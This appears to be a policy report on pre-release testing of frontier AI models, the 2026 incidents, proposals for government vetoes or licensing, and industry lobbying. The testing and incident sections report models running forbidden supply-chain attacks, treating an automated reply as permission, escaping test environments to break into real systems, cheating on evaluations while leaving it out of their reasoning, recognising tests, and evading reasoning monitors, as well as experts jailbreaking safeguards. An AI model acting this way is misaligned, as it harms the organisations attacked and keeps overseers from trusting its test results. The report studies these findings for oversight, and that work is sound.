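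In China the model would probably pass, since the standard doesn't cover virus design. If it failed, it might well be because of an answer about history. In South Korea, if the model meets the extra conditions, the developer should already have assessed the danger and told the ministry. Failing to do so would break the law, but the ministry would have to find out first. UK AISI has the people and the tests to discover the problem, but the developer would need to send it the model in time and then act on the findings. Japanese officials could ask the developer about the model and advise it to wait.

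## Does testing before release find the dangers?

Even if a developer sends its model in time and acts on the findings, the tests may miss dangers. Government testers have found serious dangers in frontier models, mainly in hacking, where it is easy to see whether an attack worked. They are worse at finding behaviour that is rare or appears only outside tests. Several of the most serious AI incidents of 2026 also happened while companies were developing or testing their models, a stage that a check at release doesn't cover.

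### What a tester does with a model

Testers want to know what a model can do, how easily a stranger could get it to do something harmful, and whether it does harmful things that nobody asked for. They measure ability on a version in which the developer has switched off the filters that block dangerous requests, because a refusal would hide what the model can do. They test the safeguards on the version the public gets.

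CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes tests of a Chinese model with published weights, which CAISI downloaded and ran on its own cloud servers. CAISI first reproduced two of the developer's results to check that it had set the model up correctly. It then gave the model 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's code engine and measured how far the model got in turning each into a working attack. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, compared with 57.2% for Claude Mythos Preview.

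To test GLM-5.2's safeguards, CAISI sent it 30 openly malicious hacking requests, with and without "jailbreaks" (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). The model refused most of them. But it never refused in ten longer tasks that involved building an attack without a stated bad purpose. CAISI's biology test is less informative because it measured how often and in how much detail the model answered sensitive questions, but not whether the answers were correct.

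An outside test can also correct a developer's claims. Z.ai rated GLM-5.2's coding between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but when CAISI ran a software test that it keeps private, the model scored well below the older Opus 4.6.

CAISI's report is dated 8 July, three weeks after GLM-5.2's release and about a month after the administration reportedly told the unit to stop publishing assessments. The halt must have come later or been narrower than reported. CAISI's testing agreements now also cover Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). But its public assessments of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are of foreign models that anyone could already download. Politicians also find such comparisons useful. When NIST announced an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek's models in 2025, Commerce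 secretary Howard Lutnick said it was clear "that American AI dominates". This political use doesn't make the measurements wrong, but it is a reason to want results for American models too.

### What the British tests found

UK AISI has published much more about American models. Its best-known test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from exploring the network to taking it over. The institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5 later finished in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

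The simulated network had no defenders, and the test did not penalize a model for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it access to the network.

The institute then spent five months building a harder test, Zero Energy, with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. The institute predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the test, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Two OpenAI models solved it the first time the institute used it.

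| Model | Test | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 2 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A setup error made the test easier than the institute intended by giving the models access to internal systems from the start, though no passwords. The network also had no human security team, and its software updates dated from before September. But Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He also warns in Infosecurity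 Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

In another test, UK AISI gave GPT-6 Astra a security task in a simulation and watched for supply-chain attacks, which were outside the task's scope. These attacks reach a target by corrupting software that it relies on. With its cyber filters off, GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never completed one. GPT-6 Astra still occasionally carried out these attacks after the institute rewrote the instructions to make the limits explicit. It often asked for permission first and got an automated reply telling it to use its judgement, which it sometimes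 treated as approval.

OpenAI's own tests had been more reassuring. In a simulation based on 54,218 of its internal coding tasks, OpenAI's monitors flagged 34 cases of more serious misbehaviour by Astra and 73 by Sol, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. OpenAI therefore describes Astra as better aligned than Sol, while UK AISI found that Astra carried out forbidden attacks nearly five times as often. Both results can be right, since ordinary coding is very different from a hacking exercise without filters. But anyone who had seen only OpenAI's results would have expected Astra, the newer model, to be safer everywhere.

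### Why a test can mislead

UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra for only four days, from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI launched it in mid-November, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. Twelve runs of 15.4 hours would take nearly eight days in sequence, so the testers had to run several at once. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours. At that speed, four days allow only two runs in sequence, so a tester who notices something odd gets one chance to change the test and try again. The public saw the results on 1 December, about two weeks after the launch, although OpenAI may have seen them sooner.

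**Weak elicitation** can make a capable model look harmless. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform at its best, with suitable instructions, tools and computing time. Mythos Preview was still improving on The Last Ones when it reached the test's limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expects that it would have done better with more. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on mathematics tests without a prompt that its developer recommended. UK AISI calls its Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. Because such results show only the minimum a model can do, they can prove that it is dangerous but not that it is safe.

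Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts any action that breaks the rules or goes outside the task, such as searching the internet for the answer. Every model it checked tried this. The Decoder reports rates from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Asking the models didn't help much, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. They also often left it out of their written reasoning. CAISI has also found cheating in its own tests. AISI's staff read the records by hand to catch it, which takes time that a short access period may not allow.

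**Models that recognise a test.** UK AISI considers the main weakness of its GPT-6 Astra experiment to be that the model may recognise it as a test. A model that suspects a test may behave better than usual, which would make the results too reassuring. It may also treat a simulation as a game in which attacks hurt nobody, in which case the 29.2% would be too high. The problem is hard to fix because models are good at working out where they are. In April 2026, UK AISI reported that an agent inside one of its sealed test environments had identified the institute by name and inferred the identity of one of its human operators.

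**Tasks that are too easy.** When two models succeed in every completed run, as both Astra models did in Zero Energy, the success rate no longer shows which is more capable. Testers can still compare time and cost, but they can't tell how much harder a task either model could manage. Some tests still leave room for higher scores. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the commercial testing company Irregular, reports that Astra solved none of the company's "Elite" challenges. Any government that uses test scores as a legal threshold, as the US review scheme does with a classified threshold, will have to keep building harder tests. UK AISI took five months to build a new test, and it was out of date when first used.

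A model can change after it is tested. According to The Decoder, the later version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave to its partners finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. The version tested earlier had finished it in 3. Two equally capable versions would differ by at least this much about a quarter of the time, so the later version wasn't necessarily better. Still, the earlier test was of a version that the partners didn't get. Publishing a model's weights creates a bigger problem, because anyone can then retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests. The AI Security Institute found in October that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models works as a safeguard, but doesn't necessarily survive retraining.

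### What 300 clean runs can show

Suppose a model does something dangerous, such as attacking a real company, in 1 of every 1,000 runs. A tester runs it 300 times. If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing nothing is:

(1 − 0.001)^300 ≈ 0.74

The tester therefore misses the behaviour about 74% of the time. Now suppose the tester has seen no dangerous act in 300 runs and wants to know how bad the model could still be. If the true rate were 1 in 100, the chance of a clean result would be:

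(1 − 0.01)^300 ≈ 0.05

That is unlikely but possible, so 300 clean runs still allow a true rate of nearly 1% at the usual 95% confidence level. (A quick way to get this limit is to divide three by the number of clean runs.)

A tester needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of catching the 1-in-1,000 behaviour. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run in Zero Energy cost $168, so 3,000 runs at that price would cost about $500,000. A frontier developer can easily afford this, but a single test of one model would use a twentieth of CAISI's annual budget.

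Short tests are good at finding a model's frequent failures but likely to miss its rare ones. The 34 serious flags in OpenAI's simulation amount to about 1 in 1,600 tasks. A tester with 300 similar tasks would have seen none about 83% of the time. Yet a million tasks, which a popular model can complete quickly, would produce more than 600 cases at that rate. If a model attacks out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs, a tester would see it happen within ten runs 97% of the time.

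Running a test more times helps only if the test resembles the situation in which the model misbehaves. According to Help Net Security, UK AISI says information from earlier incidents is valuable for assessing how models behave. UK AISI considers it an unsolved problem to find failures that no earlier model has shown.

### The incidents of 2026

In July, Hugging Face disclosed that autonomous AI agents had broken into its systems. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents were its own and had escaped from an internal security evaluation. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during its security tests, after a setup error left an outside testing environment connected to the internet. In September, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and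 opened non-public files. Help Net Security lists all three cases among incidents in which AI systems acted outside their instructions during testing.

UK AISI had its own incident in July, during 122 runs of seven models on two simulated networks. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute acknowledges that the agents targeted real people and organisations. It had given them internet access so that they could download tools and work more like human attackers, and had switched off the filters meant to stop them. According to OpenAI, nobody had told the agents explicitly what they could and couldn't do online. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, called the outcome "entirely unsurprising".

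A review before release would not have prevented these incidents. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face during a test that involved no customers. By the time of the British incident, partners already had Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so any pre-release check on those models was over. The danger came from running a very capable model with its safeguards off and access to the outside world. Testers create these conditions on purpose, and customers rarely have them. A law that required more testing without rules for containing the tests could therefore cause more such incidents.

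### Should oversight start before training or internal use?

Officials can't test a model before training starts, but they can inspect the place where it will run. They could check whether the training computers are cut off from the internet, who watches the agents, and how quickly staff can shut everything down. These checks don't require a forecast of how capable the model will be. Governments regulate laboratories that handle dangerous microbes in a similar way, by inspecting the building and procedures before anyone knows what an experiment will produce.

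A check before internal use would come later, once the model exists but before staff let it act on the company's own systems. OpenAI did something close to this voluntarily in August, when it paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent, including during training and evaluation. In its account of Astra's development, OpenAI accepts that a model with these hacking abilities needs safeguards "both during development and before deployment". The company would now find it hard to argue that earlier checks are impossible.

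These checks have weaknesses too. OpenAI's monitors read the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that models of Astra's class could evade such monitors when researchers told them to try. Better containment also makes some tests less realistic. UK AISI ran Zero Energy without internet access, but real attackers can go online to download tools and look things up.

The case for containment and monitoring rules is stronger than the case for making developers get approval for each training run. The incidents show that containment failed, but not that officials could have predicted before training which models would break out. In the United States, CAISI, the NSA and CISA issued guidance on containment and monitoring for AI agents in October, but it is voluntary.

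Testing before release would still be useful if testing also started earlier. Most people who might misuse a model can't get access to it until release, and the test results help a developer decide who should have it and with which safeguards. In one of OpenAI's internal tests, Astra discovered and used two previously unknown security flaws, according to Fortune (2026), and the company limited the model's release because of its hacking abilities. Testers also help fix the flaws they find. In 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that, combined with another technique, let an attacker take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) credits such work with real security improvements. CAISI had early access to the product but attacked the released version, so its testing was useful after launch as well.

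Safeguards have improved under this pressure. Over several generations of models, the time UK AISI's experts needed to find a jailbreak that worked on almost any request rose from minutes to several hours, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. The experts still got past the safeguards of every system they tested. Safeguards that take experts a few hours to break will stop a casual user but not a foreign intelligence service.

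Restricting a release also gives defenders time. In July the AI Security Institute found that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. Haigh expects open-weight models to match the Astra models' performance in Zero Energy during 2027, according to Diario TI. Until then, he wants organisations to treat any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier as out of date, and to install security updates on systems exposed to the internet within hours rather than days.

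## Should a government be able to refuse a release?

Officials may have no way to keep a model off the market even if a test shows that it is dangerous. China is the only country with frontier developers that requires official acceptance before a public launch. Views on whether other governments should be able to refuse a release over catastrophic risks fall into roughly four camps.

### Four positions

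The Trump administration holds that a compulsory check would slow American companies in a race they have to win, and that officials can learn what they need by working with developers who volunteer. At the UN in September 2026, Trump said he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The administration objects to making every developer ask permission, but it has been willing to stop individual models, and it forced Anthropic to withdraw two in June.

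**Disclosure and audit without a veto.** California state senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 after the governor vetoed his earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 53 has no such clause. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which supported SB 53, explains the reasoning behind laws of this kind in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He recalls that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take or how best to test for them, so detailed rules might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. In his account, disclosure would produce the evidence for a narrower law later. Wiener won a seat in Congress in November and now proposes independently verified safety standards, with fines for breaking them. Crowell & Moring's summary of his plans mentions no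 power to refuse a release.

*Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung, Anton Korinek and more than twenty co-authors, proposed safety standards, registration and reporting, and some way to make developers comply. The options it considered for compliance included licensing and giving a supervisor enforcement powers. Two months earlier, Sam Altman of OpenAI had told a Senate committee that a new agency should license AI above a certain level of capability.

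Amodei now argues for something close to this. In June he proposed that outside experts test large models for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block any model with unacceptable risks. In November he proposed extending this power to training and internal use, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

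**A pause or ban until conditions are met.** The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence at least until there is both broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably and strong public support.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar turned a similar demand into a bill in September 2026. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. The bill is known for its ban, but it also contains the clearest licensing rule of any federal proposal in this debate. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, according to the Los Angeles Times'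 *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

Sanders and Casar have had trouble defining what their bill would ban. Their 3 September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any system that can "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, which arguably describes models already on sale. When they introduced the bill three weeks later, they described superintelligence as AI that exceeds people across most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity (Orlando Advocate, *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*). But Roll Call reports that the bill would also ban systems with "precursor" abilities, such as deceiving humans, which today's models can do.

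Others would tie a pause to something easier to identify. In March Sanders introduced *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would halt construction until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI. Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill that would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards are in place.

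### Asking for brakes and asking to slow down

More than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) in July, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter doesn't call for a pause, a ban or a veto over releases, and its signatories disagree on whether anyone should use the tools. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* cites Danny Sawyer of Google, who thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good but signed because he prefers a planned response to a panicked one.

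In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies should slow down now so that safety work could keep up. He wanted independent evaluators inside each company, then coordination among democracies, then an attempt at global coordination. He also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". In 2023, he thought a pause would have been useless because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He now believes that an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk. But *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Sanders disagrees, comparing the situation to racing towards a cliff, where he says you hit the brakes.

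The proposals also differ in what happens if officials don't act.

| Proposal | What could stop a launch | If officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary cooperation | The developer's own decision, or an order under an older law | The model comes out |
| Disclosure and audit | The developer's own decision, perhaps from fear of penalties | The model comes out |
| Veto | An official finding of unacceptable risk | The model comes out after testing |
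| Licence | The lack of an approval | The model stays in |
| Ban | The law itself | The model stays in |

Amodei's proposal seems to belong in the third row, since he wants the government to be able to block a model but doesn't say that every model needs approval. His comparison with aircraft, which do need approval, suggests the fourth row.

### Can a test justify a refusal?

Today's tests can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe, so they can justify a refusal much more easily than an approval. A government that has to prove danger before it refuses a release can use existing tests, at least when the danger is hacking. If the developer had to prove safety, a strict official would approve nothing. Supporters of the 2025 statement may be content with that, because they want the burden of proof on the developer.

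Even when a model is proven to have a dangerous ability, safeguards might make its release acceptable. OpenAI released Astra with restrictions on its hacking abilities, and a reasonable official might have accepted them. No safeguards have yet withstood UK AISI's experts, so a law that required unbreakable ones would probably block every model. Amodei wants standards that rise with a model's capability, which is sensible, but legislators would still have to decide how much protection is enough for a given ability.

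In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz suspects that companies could easily game compulsory risk reports. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53 and kept another for its own use. Embedded evaluators might help, because they can watch how a company trains a model instead of relying on its reports or a few days of testing. Amodei cites the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks as an example. But Mowshowitz says AI companies have not given their evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

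### Medicines and aircraft

Amodei compares frontier AI to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are useful but can kill many people if badly designed. Since 1938, American law has required drug companies to show that a new medicine is safe before they sell it, and since 1962 they have also had to show that it works. A company first needs clearance to test the drug on people. It then starts with a few volunteers and moves to hundreds or thousands of patients, usually comparing them with others who don't get the drug.

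Part of the drug approval model carries over well to AI. People who live near a target of AI-assisted sabotage can't judge a model's hidden dangers, just as patients can't judge a pill's. Developers already release some models to a few partners first, much as a drug company starts with a small trial. Drug companies also need clearance before the first human trial, which is a precedent for checking a model before the developer's own staff use it.

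But unlike a medicine, which is a fixed substance with a stated use, a model has thousands of uses and changes after release. Some of its users may also want to do harm, whereas patients in a drug trial aren't trying to turn the medicine into a weapon. Researchers also can't run controlled trials of harms such as an engineered pandemic.

Drug approval is also far too slow to copy. Amodei says it typically takes seven to eight years. Eight years ago, OpenAI's latest language model was the original GPT, which struggled to write a coherent page. In the same essay, Amodei complains that drug regulators are too slow and sceptical even for the medicines AI will help design.

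With aircraft, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies a new design before airlines can fly it, reviews later changes and can ground a whole fleet. Its guidance for large airliners requires any failure that would destroy the aircraft to be extremely improbable, meaning about one in a billion flight hours. Test flights can't demonstrate that. By the rule of thumb for clean runs, the manufacturer would need:

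3 ÷ 0.000000001 = 3 billion flight hours without a catastrophic failure

Engineers instead calculate the figure from the known failure rates of parts and from well-understood physics. A neural network has no parts with known failure rates, so an AI regulator could not calculate the chance of a disaster this way and would have only test results, the equivalent of the test flights.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows another weakness of certification. The FAA left much of the work to Boeing's own employees, and officials didn't fully understand a new piece of flight-control software. Crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. An AI regulator would depend at least as heavily on the developer's knowledge. After the second crash the FAA grounded the aircraft for 20 months, so the power to withdraw a product was useful even though certification had failed.

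### Would a delay hand the lead to China?

Amodei estimates that American frontier developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan account of his November essay. CAISI estimates that DeepSeek V4 Pro is about eight months behind, which fits that range.

Each day a release is delayed shortens this lead by less than a day. While officials review a finished model for 30 or 90 days, the developer can keep using it to build the next one. The company does lose sales, which pay for computing power, and its customers have to wait.

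Rules that delay the research itself are more costly. To slow recursive self-improvement, Amodei wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable new model to improve the next generation. Suppose a company normally needs six months per generation and the rule adds a full three. After two years it would have made only as much progress as it would otherwise have made in 16 months:

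24 × 6/9 = 16 months

Losing those eight months is enough to use up an average lead. That figure is close to the worst case, because researchers could keep working with the older model in the meantime. Anthropic is trying out a wait of only 14 days, with an exemption for safety and security work.

Amodei would instead protect the lead with limits on chip exports to China and stronger protection against the theft and distillation of models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. These measures could preserve enough of the lead to allow a slowdown, but they could also make Beijing less willing to join one. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the Chinese newspaper Global Times described Amodei's September plan as an attempt "to curb China's AI development".

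Sanders would rather negotiate, as Ronald Reagan did with Mikhail Gorbachev over nuclear weapons. Inspectors could count missiles, but nobody has yet shown that they could reliably detect a secret training run. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, wants an enforceable and verifiable deal with China, but he declined to endorse the Sanders-Casar ban and called for "a more measured approach". So the worry about China is a strong argument against a long pause in one country, but a much weaker one against a pre-release review lasting a few weeks.

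### Could small and open developers bear the cost?

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, thinks Amodei's rules would let large companies with plenty of lawyers keep new competitors out of the market. The thresholds in Anthropic's June proposal partly address this concern. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that the rules would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either have over $500 million in AI revenue or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Very few start-ups meet these thresholds, and the companies that do can easily afford the tests.

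The proposal may become stricter, because Anthropic wants to replace the compute threshold with one based on capability. A small company with an unusually efficient model would then be exempt only if it passed the tests for company size. If legislators dropped those tests too, the company would need the lawyers Le Pogam mentions.

A power to refuse releases would be a bigger problem for developers who publish their weights. Nobody can recall published weights, so an official who approves an open model in effect approves every modified copy of it. A cautious regulator would therefore refuse open models more often, including many that would have caused no harm. A US regulator also couldn't stop a Chinese developer from publishing a similar model, so American researchers might end up with foreign open models and no domestic ones.

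### Would officials abuse the power?

Le Pogam also complains that Amodei has thought hard about making AI behave but not at all about making officials behave. That isn't quite fair, because in June Amodei proposed limiting the veto to his four dangers and adding safeguards against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions", although he didn't describe these safeguards.

There is good reason to worry about government discretion over releases. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, a Council on Foreign Relations commentary on the June export order, calls the government's stated security concerns "undefined". It also mentions a report that Anthropic had placed about six engineers with the NSA to help with offensive cyber operations. The NSA also decides which models need closer review, so it may be judging a supplier whose product it wants to use.

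But the government issued that export order without a licensing law. Even without a new veto power, developers could face arbitrary orders as long as officials can stretch older statutes. A new law could include the protections that the FRONTIER Act proposes for emergency orders, such as written findings and a route to court. But it would also give officials influence over every launch by a covered company, whereas export orders have so far been rare.

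Under a licensing system, an official who wanted to punish a company for an unrelated dispute could keep its next model off the market by delaying the review. If the government instead had a veto with a deadline, the company could release the model unless the official decided to block it, and a court could examine that decision. This seems the best reason to prefer a veto to a licence, though a slow or understaffed agency might miss the deadline and let a dangerous model through. Under either design, an administration that sees AI as a race might never refuse a release.

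### Could lawsuits do the work instead?

Some people would rather leave the matter to the courts. In Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* (October 2025), Dean Ball proposed that large developers disclose how they manage frontier risks, while ordinary common-law liability compensates people harmed by AI. A company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to test carefully, and no official has to predict which model will cause harm. Congress could strengthen this incentive. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would let victims sue over hacking by AI agents. Another, from Senator Marsha Blackburn, would give developers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm to users, according to her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*.

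Liability suits an incident like the break-in at Hugging Face, where the victim is known, the damage is limited and the developer can pay. It works less well for a catastrophe. If a company worth $100 billion causes $1 trillion of damage, it can pay at most a tenth, so its owners have too little reason to prevent the rest. Victims of an engineered disease might also never find out which model helped make it. Amodei wants both systems, with no immunity for companies that merely follow the safety rules. The limit on what a company can pay supports his view that liability should not be the only system.

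### A break-even sum

Suppose that reviewing one model delays its release at a cost of $1 billion, and that the catastrophe people fear would cost $1 trillion. Both figures are invented. The review pays for itself if it lowers the chance of the catastrophe by more than:

$1 billion ÷ $1 trillion = 0.001, or 0.1 percentage points

A review that lowered the chance from 0.5% to 0.3% would save $2 billion on average, twice its cost. One that lowered it from 0.5% to 0.45% would save only $500 million and wouldn't be worth the delay.

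People who accept this arithmetic can still disagree about every input, starting with the cost. Society loses less than the company loses in sales, because many customers will use an older model or a competitor's, but it loses more if the new model would have found a medicine or helped a hospital fix its computers. The cost also applies to every model reviewed, including the harmless ones. Thirty reviews a year at $1 billion each would have to prevent an expected $30 billion of damage a year to justify their cost.

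The harm is even harder to estimate. Amodei worries that a swarm of AI agents could soon take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. At $300 billion in damage, the break-even point rises to about 0.33 percentage points. Some supporters of the Sanders-Casar bill fear human extinction. If extinction counts as a nearly unlimited loss, almost any review or ban is worthwhile, so the calculation can't help governments choose between them.

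The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take the opposite view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI's effects to spread over decades and people to stay in control, and they would rather make society more resilient to accidents and attacks. They think drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology.

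The most contested input is how far a review lowers the risk. This depends on at least three guesses: the chance that the model would lead to a catastrophe, the chance that testers notice the danger, and the chance that refusal prevents the harm instead of postponing it until someone else releases a similar model. An optimist about review might put these at 2%, 50% and 20%:

0.02 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.002, or 0.2 percentage points

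That is twice the break-even point. A sceptic might choose 1%, 30% and 10%:

0.01 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.0003, or 0.03 percentage points

The sceptic's figure is less than a third of what the review needs. None of these guesses is absurd, and no existing data would show which set is more accurate.

These sums also compare a review with doing nothing, but American developers already test their models and sometimes hold them back, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. A legal veto adds safety mainly when testers find a serious danger and the developer wants to release the model anyway. That may be rare among the companies that now cooperate, but competition could make it more common, and under a voluntary system the government couldn't block the release.

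## How do AI companies influence the rules?

AI companies help decide whether a government power to refuse releases of their models becomes law. They lobby officials, supply technical knowledge and proposed wording, and hire people from government. They also make voluntary promises before legislators have agreed on a rule, and their executives and investors fund election campaigns.

Some industry influence is useful, because officials can hardly write sensible rules for frontier models without talking to people who have built one. The harmful kind is regulatory capture, which *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence. By this definition, lobbying isn't capture if it fails or if the resulting rule serves the public interest. Capture is hard to prove because people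 disagree about which rules do.

### What research on capture has found

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. In 15 of them, experts named agenda-setting as a way companies influence policy, meaning that companies affect which problems and solutions officials consider at all. Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews, influence over academic research in 10, and companies' control of information about their models in nine. Only four experts thought donations were an important channel, but the interviews took place 18 months before the first big AI campaign committee started.

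Most interviewees didn't think companies had captured American AI policy. They worried mainly that companies would get weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using rules against competitors. The sample was small and not random, and it included nobody who then worked for a developer of general-purpose models. The study also records experts' impressions and couldn't compare finished rules with what companies had asked for, because hardly any existed yet.

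In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) searched 100 news articles for 27 patterns of corporate influence and found 249 instances. One of the most common was the claim that regulation stifles innovation. However, the researchers chose 25 of the articles because they dealt with capture, and the list of patterns includes ordinary lobbying. Two people labelled each article separately, and for 35 articles they had no label in common until they discussed it. The count is better evidence that companies try to influence policy in many ways than that they succeed.

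*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested the theory that companies win by overwhelming officials with technical material. The study examined 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. In comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. This counts against the theory, at least for public comments. But private meetings leave no such record, and a company that already has an official's attention may not need to cite evidence.

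### Lobbying in Washington

American companies must report their federal lobbying spending every quarter. Meta spent $5.9 million from July to September 2026, the most of any big technology company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) gives figures for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia for the same quarter. The table's figures for Google and Microsoft are quarterly averages for the first half of the year, calculated from totals in Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*.

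| Company | Federal lobbying per quarter, 2026 | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.9 million | July–September |
| Google | About $3.3 million | Average, January–June |
| Microsoft | About $2.5 million | Average, January–June |
| Nvidia | $2.15 million | July–September |
| Anthropic | $2.11 million | July–September |
| OpenAI | $1.53 million | July–September |

Google and Microsoft have spent roughly this much on lobbying for years. OpenAI and Anthropic are catching up fast. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI nearly doubled its spending and Anthropic nearly tripled its own. Anthropic, which asks for more regulation than most of its competitors, now spends more on lobbying than OpenAI.

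*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog group POGO, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter, 61% more than a year earlier. The figures in the table add up to only $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to different accounting methods, so comparisons between the companies are approximate.

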